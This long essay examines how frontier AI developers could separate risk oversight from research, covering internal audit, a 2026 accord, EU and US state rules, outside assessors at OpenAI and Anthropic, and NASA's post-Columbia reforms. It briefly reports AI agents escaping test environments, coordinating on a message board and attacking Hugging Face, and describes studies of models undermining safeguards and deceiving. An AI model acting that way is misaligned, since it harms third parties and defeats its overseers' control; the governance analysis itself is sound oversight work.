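*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's decisions. An audit of the model checks, for instance, whether a test for dangerous capabilities measured real behaviour. This kind of audit is the most expensive, needs scarce specialists and goes out of date quickly as users find new ways past the safeguards.

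An audit of decisions is cheap because it relies on interviews and documents, but it can miss technical failures. In 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but intruders broke in through a weakness that the company knew about and had not repaired.

Audits of systems are the most relevant to the incidents of 2026. They test whether logs record the right events, whether alarms reach somebody who can act, and whether responders can contain a problem under real conditions. Ordinary computer auditors have most of the skills needed. An auditor could have staged a harmless alarm during a test at OpenAI to see whether the on-call staff would stop the run. The auditor could also have listed the activities that the company's automated monitors covered and noticed that cybersecurity tests were missing.

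It is less certain that she would have looked there. Auditors work from a board-approved plan, usually annual, that focuses on the greatest known risks. Anthropic's security staff overlooked tests run by outside partners even during a company-wide effort to improve its defences, and an auditor might have left them out of the plan for the same reason.

Audits are also slow. Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year, but major AI models were appearing about every 110 days in 2024, so three could come out between audits. Even an urgent review takes six to eight weeks. At OpenAI, roughly six weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the attack on Hugging Face, so an auditor who started work at that first sighting might not have reported until the attack was under way. Auditors can improve the arrangements for stopping a test, but a company still needs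 someone else to stop it.

The paper recommends that a developer employ its own head of audit, who can bring in outside specialists. Staff auditors can examine secret material on site and remember the company's earlier commitments. Outsiders add expertise and make the findings more credible. A company can change the balance between staff and outside auditors as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018, later combined outside auditors with its own, and by 2024 did most of the work itself.

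Outside specialists may still have to rely on what the company tells them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it inspected little of the sensitive evidence and relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions. Limiting access in this way protects secrets, but even an honest company can give incomplete answers, as Anthropic did in its first account of its 2026 breaches. An internal auditor could check the answers against the company's records.

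### Schuett's own objections

Schuett accepts that auditors would annoy senior researchers and might delay launches. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in its methods and could have added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay may also benefit the company, citing Alphabet's loss of $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But a model that helps a few people build weapons might not cause its maker such a loss until somebody used it that way, so a chief executive who wants to avoid embarrassment could still resent the auditor.

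Senior managers can also influence auditors informally, whatever the organisation chart looks like. In other industries, critics complain that auditors arrive too late or side with the managers they are supposed to check. To address these problems, Schuett proposes adding outside assessors.

Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. A safety researcher who becomes an auditor should not examine controls she recently helped design. But at a small company she may be the only auditor who understands them, and a waiting period would leave the work to a colleague who might miss flaws.

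Schuett also warns that directors can receive too many reports. By the end of 2026, OpenAI's directors could have been hearing from its Safety Advisory Group, its head of safety and several outside organisations. He wants the different checkers to use the same terms and, where appropriate, write joint reports. This would save the directors time, but mild wording in a joint report may hide a disagreement they need to know about.

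### The record in banking

Banks have used the model the longest, and their experience is discouraging in places. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, suggested a similar approach in 1999, and a British regulator described the model in 2003. The financial crisis began in 2007, partly because risk management had failed at many institutions. In response, regulators paid more attention to chief risk officers and recommended the three lines more widely.

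By 2021, nearly all banks in some countries had adopted the model. In a survey of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said their institution had adopted it. Credit Suisse collapsed two years later. Widespread adoption does not prevent a large bank from failing, though one failure cannot show how many others the model prevented, and some banks may have failed because they ran the model badly.

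Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Some evidence supports internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. This evidence is weak because an audit may reassure managers without making their units safer.

Critics have identified several reasons why the model failed in banks. Traders earned more by taking risks than by avoiding them. Risk staff worked close to the traders and adopted their attitudes, or lacked the expertise to challenge them. Some did not realise that they saw only what the traders chose to show them.

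AI developers could easily repeat all of this. Their researchers want to launch models, and the gap in expertise may be wider than in banking because so few people understand the newest models. A fairly simple way to solve one problem is to let the risk function's staff read test records and security logs directly instead of waiting for summaries. The staff would need the time and skill to interpret what they read, but a researcher could no longer keep a bad result from them by leaving it out of a report.

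Another criticism is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". OpenAI had a version of this problem when word of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders handling the July outage. A risk department could make this worse if it became one more place to leave a warning. It would help if every incident report went to the chief risk officer and she had to decide, by a deadline, who would deal with it.

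### What specialists thought in 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 specialists about 50 practices that leading AI developers might adopt. Fifty-one specialists (55.4%) replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They included 25 people from AI developers, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society. Some respondents belonged to more than one group, and others worked elsewhere.

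Among all 51 respondents, 86.3% agreed that developers should have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Of the 37 who answered the question about a board risk committee, 81.1% wanted one, and of the 38 who answered the question about a chief risk officer, 78.9% wanted one.

These figures are less impressive when compared with the rest of the survey. Agreement averaged 85.2% across the listed practices, so support for internal audit was ordinary, and it was lower than the 98% for outside audits of models. Respondents did not have to consider costs or choose between practices, and half of them finished in 11 minutes or less. Those who agreed that a developer should have a chief risk officer did not say whether the officer should be able to delay a launch.

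Schuett and colleagues mainly surveyed specialists in AI safety and governance whom they already knew about. They suggested that later surveys include people from aviation, nuclear power and safety engineering, who would have more experience of such arrangements. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the company-wide approach that a chief risk officer would normally run.

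Respondents at AI developers were less supportive of internal audit than academics were, and more supportive of a board committee. Perhaps they preferred oversight by directors who meet a few times a year to oversight by auditors who work inside the company. But the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance.

The survey also predates OpenAI's Preparedness team and its board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. Respondents might now have stronger views on whether a board can act on what its auditors tell it.

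### Review boards for publications and models

Two respondents suggested that developers have some kind of internal review board. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues proposed one in detail in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, also in 2023. Their Catastrophic Risk Review Board would advise a developer's leadership before the developer published a paper or shared a model that might help cause a disaster. The board would include at least one member from each of the technical safety, governance and security teams.

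The members would first read a paper's summary and decide whether it needed a review. If so, they would consider the paper's long-term effects and recommend publishing it, withholding it, or publishing it without certain details, such as how the developer trained the model. Wasil and colleagues expected three to ten full reviews at the publication rate of the time. They wanted caution because a company can release a secret later but cannot take it back once it is published.

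The board could be useful before anyone has a product to sell. Researchers would consult it when planning a project, particularly before a large training run, and changing a plan is far easier than cancelling a launch. Its members would also pool knowledge that separate departments might not share.

However, the board would have only weak independence. Each developer would decide whether the board's recommendations were binding. Members would keep their ordinary jobs and managers, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that they might fear retaliation for opposing a release their leaders wanted. The suggested protection is mostly for leaders to support the board openly and give members a way to raise concerns. Members would also weigh the company's interests alongside the danger, much as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was meant to do under the company's 2023 rules.

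Board members could also end up judging their own work. A security engineer, for example, could have to review the release of a model whose protections she had built. She could describe the protections to the other members and leave the recommendation to a colleague. Similarly, members from the governance team should not also lobby.

Every extra reviewer or auditor also knows the company's secrets and could leak them. Wasil and colleagues illustrate the danger by supposing that each person has a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ. They correctly calculate this as 92% for 500 people. For 100 people they give 60%, but that is the chance that nobody leaks it, and the chance of a leak is about 39%. Adding ten auditors to those 100 people would raise it to about 42%. The 99.5% is only an assumption,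 but the example suggests that a small audit team adds little to the danger when many researchers already have access.

### How far developers have gone

Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet already had internal auditors in 2022, but Schuett thought they often neglected AI's dangers to society. When he revised his article on internal audit in 2024, he found no public sign that any frontier developer had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function for these dangers. He noted that developers might have had these without announcing them, and some may have introduced them since.

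Stelling and colleagues assessed Microsoft's safety framework in 2025. They gave it no marks for a central risk function or for having people who could challenge management's decisions on risk, and half marks for internal audit. Microsoft had said that its auditors cover the framework, but it had not said whether they test the safeguards or only check that staff followed the procedure. If they only check procedure, they could approve a well-documented launch of a dangerous model.

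Outside pressure for a risk function and an internal audit is growing. The EU's code of practice requires each signatory to make a board or similar body responsible for checking how the signatory manages the largest risks, and the White House Accord of September 2026 has similar layers of oversight. Anthropic also became a listed company that November, and investors generally expect listed companies to have internal auditors, though perhaps mainly to check the accounts.

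Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already does much of what a chief risk officer would do, but she shares the final decision on risky models, so she helps take the risks she is supposed to check. An internal auditor could judge whether the officer's decisions were good if the board explicitly made that part of the auditor's job.

At OpenAI, an auditor would be most useful to the nonprofit's part-time safety committee. She should report to that committee, and the nonprofit should pay her. Under the usual arrangement, she would report to the company's own board, where Altman has a seat.

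## The White House Accord, the binding rules and the first outside assessors

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who now uses that term for artificial intelligence. They promised to adopt something close to the three lines model, with an outside assessor added. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the agreement creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

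### The four clauses

The first clause calls for each company to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, "during training and deployment". It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and states that models should not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. The clause covers most of what security and dual-use staff do. It also applies before a model goes on sale, which is when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents caused damage.

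Under the second clause, each company will "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that faults get fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording. Beyond the word "empower", the clause does not describe the team's authority, and it does not expressly require the team to be separate from the people who run the controls. But the fourth clause lists "the teams operating the controls" separately from the internal auditors, which suggests that the drafters had two groups in mind. A developer that let the people who built a filter also certify it would have trouble reconciling that with the text.

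The third clause introduces "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Each company chooses its own, because the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The auditor has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a developer intends its filter to stop nine out of ten requests for help with a pathogen. If the filter does so, the auditor would have to report that it works as intended, even if she thinks one in ten is far too many to let through.

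Finally, each company will designate an independent board committee to oversee the teams running the controls, the internal auditors and the outside assessor, and to receive reports from all of them. This is the most useful of the four clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness team lost its monthly report to the board in April 2025, and a company that followed the clause literally would have to let staff in that position report to the directors again. OpenAI already has a suitable committee. Anthropic's trust sits outside the board, so Anthropic needs to designate some directors to meet the clause.

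### What the accord leaves to each company

A company could comply with all four clauses by employing three checkers with no guaranteed budget or computing power. It could also reassign the head of the internal team the day after she wrote a critical report.

The accord gives nobody an express power to stop a release. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems, and a determined chair could argue that a launch should wait for the fixes. But the clause sets no deadline, so the chief executive could reply that engineers will fix the problems after the launch.

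The accord also doesn't require companies to separate their checkers from policy staff. Anthropic could put its red team back under its chief lobbyist without breaking any of the clauses. No clause requires a company to tell a government what its auditors have found. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and each can decide whether to send an engineer or a lobbyist.

Trump praised the arrangement, telling reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That fairly describes the enforcement, but a public promise can still have legal consequences. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled its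 tests, and a state could make a similar argument against a company that announced four layers of checks and never built them. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring separation inside a company. In the eighth commitment of its safety chapter, signatories promise to define who at every level of the organisation is responsible for "systemic risk" (large-scale harm from the most capable models), give those people appropriate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.

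The code divides responsibility much as the three lines model does. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company handles the risk. Executives such as the heads of research or product are responsible for the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce the risk. Someone such as a head of internal audit then assures the overseers that the system works. The code presumes that a company with these arrangements has met its promise on responsibilities. A company may organise itself differently, but the presumption then no longer applies.

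Mia Glaese of OpenAI could not be the monitoring executive under that arrangement because she runs research as well as safety. OpenAI would have to appoint someone else or defend another structure. But the restriction does not mention lobbying, so a developer could appoint its head of policy as the monitor and still benefit from the presumption.

The resources in the commitment include people, money, computing power and access to information, a broader list than in any other rule discussed here, though the code sets no amounts. The code also treats sufficient independence for risk-assessment staff as one sign of a healthy culture, but it does not give them fixed terms or reserve the power to dismiss them for the board.

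Companies sign the code voluntarily, and Meta declined in 2025. But the EU's AI Act requires every developer of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not it has signed. Following the code is a recognised way to show compliance, and a company that doesn't sign has to show it by other means. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

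### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes the internal governance practices for ensuring staff carry it out. The law does not prescribe those practices, so a developer could state that its assessors report to the head of sales and still comply.

But SB 53 also requires a developer to follow what it has published, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer's framework said that only the board could dismiss its chief assessor, the state could enforce that promise until the developer changed the framework. The developer would have to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company that wants to bind itself can therefore do so, but the same rule gives its lawyers a reason to prefer phrases like "may consider", which Stelling and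 colleagues found in many frameworks.

The law helps individual assessors more directly. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. An assessor can therefore lawfully raise concerns without going through the chief executive. The law protects her for reporting but does not guarantee her post, so the company could still reorganise her team, and she would have to argue in court about its motive.

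New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Both laws require disclosure but let the company decide whom assessors report to.

Illinois' SB 315 requires audits, which neither of the other two states does. An audit goes further than disclosure because someone has to check the developer's account of itself. The requirement gives the auditor some independence from the company, but it doesn't separate the company's own assessors from their colleagues in sales or policy. And if an auditor can measure a developer only against the developer's own framework, a vague framework will make the audit easy to pass.

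### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named its first embedded assessors, outsiders who work temporarily within the company, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. ITPro reported that OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and that it said the work supported its commitments under the accord.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or on their successors. This includes whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during use inside OpenAI, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on these subjects before, so its staff already know a good deal about the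 company's models but also have a working relationship to preserve.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and may read the models' raw written reasoning and many records of earlier runs. They can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the workspace. Each team member needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

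METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. The two have tentatively agreed on a second assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

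Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI said the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire stayed independent as a company, but helping OpenAI debug its models is different from assessing them.

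None of the four is tasked with assessing whether OpenAI's models could help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, although the accord lists both dangers. OpenAI said that this first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and that it will continue to work with other outside organisations. That focus is a sensible place to start after the summer's incidents, but it leaves most dual-use assessment to OpenAI's own staff and any outside testers it brings in for a particular release.

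### Talking to employees and publishing the results

Apollo's team may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who sees someone ignoring an alarm therefore cannot discuss it privately with an assessor unless OpenAI has already approved her. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees who have not been approved.

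Apollo may not publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having gossip published as a finding. Apollo may also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. This should discourage OpenAI from refusing without good reason, since readers would notice.

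OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce accepted a further restriction and may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was such a model, so if Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could not tell the public.

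The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive Transluce's full, uncut report. Transluce must first raise disputes over access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate them to executives and the committee. If that is not enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. These terms are a considerable improvement for part-time directors who have depended on briefings from management. The report would be even more useful if it assessed a pending launch instead of the general quality of OpenAI's tests.

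### "Employee-like access"

In September, Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, but Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

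Her count matches OpenAI's descriptions, in which the company promises conversations with researchers only to Apollo and Transluce. It may be slightly too low, because Goodfire's staff can hardly help OpenAI's researchers without speaking to them. Her point about Slack is stronger, because in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, several teams each had some of the important information but had not put it together. An assessor who could search their messages might have put it together, whereas one with a list of approved interviewees would have needed to know whom to ask.

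Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors may investigate and gives each one different terms. It notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, which could cover almost anything in an AI laboratory. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' announcements support most of what it reports about the terms.

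thezvi, who welcomes the agreements as better than nothing and considers the four organisations credible, makes what may be the most important criticism. None of the assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. METR's planned work on monitoring would come nearest. A check of that kind could have established who allowed testing to resume on 7 July, a question that METR's earlier investigation left aside.

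OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Starting small is reasonable when outsiders will handle secrets worth billions of dollars, and Transluce already expects a broader assessment in early 2027, with details still to be settled. But the lack of standards does not explain the gap between the promise and the terms, because Anthropic had agreed to much wider access a month earlier under the same conditions.

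Three former OpenAI safety researchers, all closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, also criticised the agreements. thezvi writes that OpenAI had recently fired them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three have a grievance against the company, and it is unclear whether the dismissals were justified. Still, employees thinking of approaching an assessor will remember the dismissals. SB 53 may not protect those employees, since the law does not list outside assessors among the recipients of reports.

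### How far Anthropic has kept its pledge

Anthropic made its promise first, in Amodei's essay of 12 September, and has carried out more of it. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, desks, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture.

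Anthropic excluded details of its architecture from what it shares with the evaluators because they may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them. It also encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, whereas at OpenAI an unapproved conversation has to stop until the company joins it. To protect Anthropic's secrets, METR keeps the team's work from the rest of its staff, even those working with Anthropic on other projects.

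Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it considers a redaction excessive. These terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Anthropic's other assessors have much less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights after this review. For now, Anthropic can prevent publication in the field where an outside check on dual-use work would be especially valuable.

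The third partner is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also earns fees by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. It would lose credibility if it approved a dangerous model, but Arthur Andersen faced the same risk with Enron and still approved its misleading accounts. METR, which is funded by donations, mostly avoids this conflict of interest.

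METR's team of six is also very small for a company of Anthropic's size, with about one person for every 900 employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs compared the team unfavourably with the resident examiners at large banks, which Anthropic had used as an analogy for its plan. He predicts in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week. These opinions are compatible, since giving six people wide access is a good start, even though it is a poor substitute for an inspectorate.

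### An assessor who disagreed

In November METR published an outside assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, after 11 weeks of work that included access to internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

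METR also contradicted Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold and said that the public Risk Report understated the acceleration. It published the review two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. An internal assessor would have needed her employer's permission to publish the same criticism.

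Readers had to take much of METR's evidence on trust, because Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might help other companies accelerate too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) also identifies him as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he shares responsibility for the Risk Reports that METR was criticising. His argument may be right, and METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions about the August report. But it would be better for somebody else, perhaps a director chosen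 by the trust, to decide which evidence against an official's own report the public may see.

McCandlish also has some independence because he, like Jack Clark, is one of the seven founders, so the chief executive could not easily push him aside. An officer hired from outside to succeed him would not have that protection.

McCandlish said that METR's November work had started earlier and was separate from the embedded programme. That work shows what METR can find with wide access to data, but it does not yet show how effective six people working at the company will be.

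### Whether outsiders can replace internal separation

If outside assessors were strong enough, a developer might not need to keep its own assessors separate. Its safety staff could sit with the researchers, help design the models and advise on every small decision, as OpenAI's executives want, while METR or a similar body provided the independent judgement. The company would keep the advantages of integration and would not have to protect internal assessors from their own managers.

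The 2026 agreements do not go nearly that far, partly because most of the outsiders' work starts from what insiders have produced. Transluce will examine tests that OpenAI's staff designed, and SecureBio is reviewing a chapter that Anthropic wrote. If a manager has already persuaded the internal team to drop an awkward test, a reviewer may notice that it is missing but will have no result to read. Outsiders with employee-like access can run their own tests, though six people can run only a few.

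Outside reviews also come too late for some decisions. For the developer with ten days until its launch, a six-week review would finish a month after customers had received the model. An agent that escapes from a test at night leaves even less time, and none of the announced agreements gives an outsider the power to stop a run or a release. METR could publish severe criticism afterwards, but the immediate decision would still depend on the person on duty and whoever could overrule her.

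The company cannot fire METR's staff, but it also keeps some influence over the outside assessors. It chooses which organisations to invite, agrees the scope and decides whether to ask them back. Transluce hopes for a longer assessment next year and could lose that chance by being difficult in the first six weeks. An independent funder could pay the assessors, but they would still need the company's permission to enter the building unless a law gave them access.

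Outside assessors are better placed than any employee to speak in public. They can report that a company refused them evidence, as METR did. Employees know which logs to ask for and which experiments went unreported, and they could tell the assessors if they were protected against dismissal. Independent assessors and protected employees therefore support each other, but OpenAI's terms are weakest on contact between the two. OpenAI could easily improve them by letting any member of its security and assessment staff talk to an assessor without first telling the company. The rule on confirming employees' statements would still keep unproven accusations out of the published reports.

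## Two older separations: NASA engineering and Wall Street research

In 2003 NASA and ten Wall Street banks each had to rethink the position of staff who were supposed to give honest judgements. NASA's safety staff depended for money on the space shuttle programme they were checking, and after the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* an accident board recommended separating them from it. The banks' analysts told the public which shares to buy while their colleagues sold services to the companies behind those shares, and regulators required the banks to separate the two groups.

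### Safety staff on the shuttle programme's budget

NASA had tried to make its safety staff independent before. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress required separate safety offices, but the programmes they oversaw still funded them. The commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* disaster wanted a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA opened a safety office that July, but its head had no direct authority, and safety staff at the space centres still relied on the programmes for funding.

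The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how little changed afterwards. In 1990 Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation and called for central funding, which NASA did not adopt. By 2003 the shuttle programme was buying safety services from the centres, so the people being inspected were the inspectors' customers. One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held safety roles for the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, and had to give headquarters an independent assessment of their own activities.

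Outside reviewers sometimes missed the decline. In 1996 NASA began handing much of the shuttle's operation, including safety work, to a single contractor. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after the Apollo fire, reviewed the change that year and found no unacceptable new risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the safety organisation was not independent enough and that cost-cutting was weakening the programme's control of risk.

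### The foam strike

*Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. A team of engineers asked for pictures of the orbiter in flight to judge the damage. Shuttle managers refused, having decided early on that foam was a maintenance problem. The engineers then had to prove that the flight was unsafe without pictures that might have shown it, though the investigators thought the managers should have had to prove it was safe.

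Safety staff attended the main meetings but said little. They could not run detailed analyses of their own, so any of them who objected would have been arguing with people who knew more. Worried engineers at two NASA centres exchanged emails about the foam, but the emails never reached the mission's managers.

The programme had also become used to waiving its own requirements. It listed 4,222 hazards that could each destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A waiver can be reasonable, because engineers cannot always redesign a part. But the managers who decided which faults were acceptable also wanted the shuttle to fly on time.

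### An authority over the exceptions

The Columbia board recommended moving control of the technical rules from the shuttle programme to an independent authority. The authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority would be able to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal.

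This went further than Caputo's proposal or the three lines model, neither of which gives a checker the power to refuse. In 2002 a task force had suggested giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" that NASA would need to certify a flight. The Columbia board thought this solution imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations. A body with authority over waivers would also act much earlier, while engineers could still fix the part.

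The board took its ideas partly from the US Navy, whose nuclear-powered ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The head of the Navy's reactor programme serves at least eight years, and the programme's engineers control technical requirements separately from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The board also drew on the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. About 2.9% of those launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones.

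These figures are weak evidence for the effect of separation alone. The Air Force may have chosen more reliable rockets or paid for more testing, and the Navy also trains its staff constantly and asks for dissenting opinions. The Navy's independent engineers also stay close to the work, because key headquarters staff regularly rotate into field posts.

The investigators also found that NASA's system safety engineers, who look for hazards in the design as a whole, were too separate from the mainstream engineers to influence the design. NASA's safety staff therefore depended on the programme for money but were distant from its daily decisions. OpenAI's executives are right that distance weakens safety work, but working more closely with engineers would not have helped a NASA inspector whose job depended on the manager she contradicted.

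### What NASA built and then revised

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that people inside NASA would resist the changes. To keep up the pressure, the board's *Recommendations* called for NASA to report its progress to Congress every year.

NASA first created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which NASA (2004) described as already providing independent tests and analysis across the agency. Under NASA's founding plan, the centre had its own engineering chain of command and received its funding through the headquarters safety office. Any employee could take a technical concern to it, including an engineer whose manager had refused a request for pictures.

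NASA set up the authority by giving named engineers around the agency power over particular technical requirements, rather than by creating a large new department. According to SpaceRef, the task group that monitored the shuttle's return to flight judged that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. After the first flight, in 2005, a new administrator and the chief engineer moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments.

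The revised scheme has three kinds of technical authority, one each for engineering, safety, and health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* presents the scheme as carrying out the board's recommendation. NASA's official presentation *Technical Authority Process* describes the programmes and the technical authorities as organisationally and financially separate. This lets an engineer work with a project every day while her authority comes from outside it. A project manager who wants to depart from a technical requirement has to ask her or someone above her.

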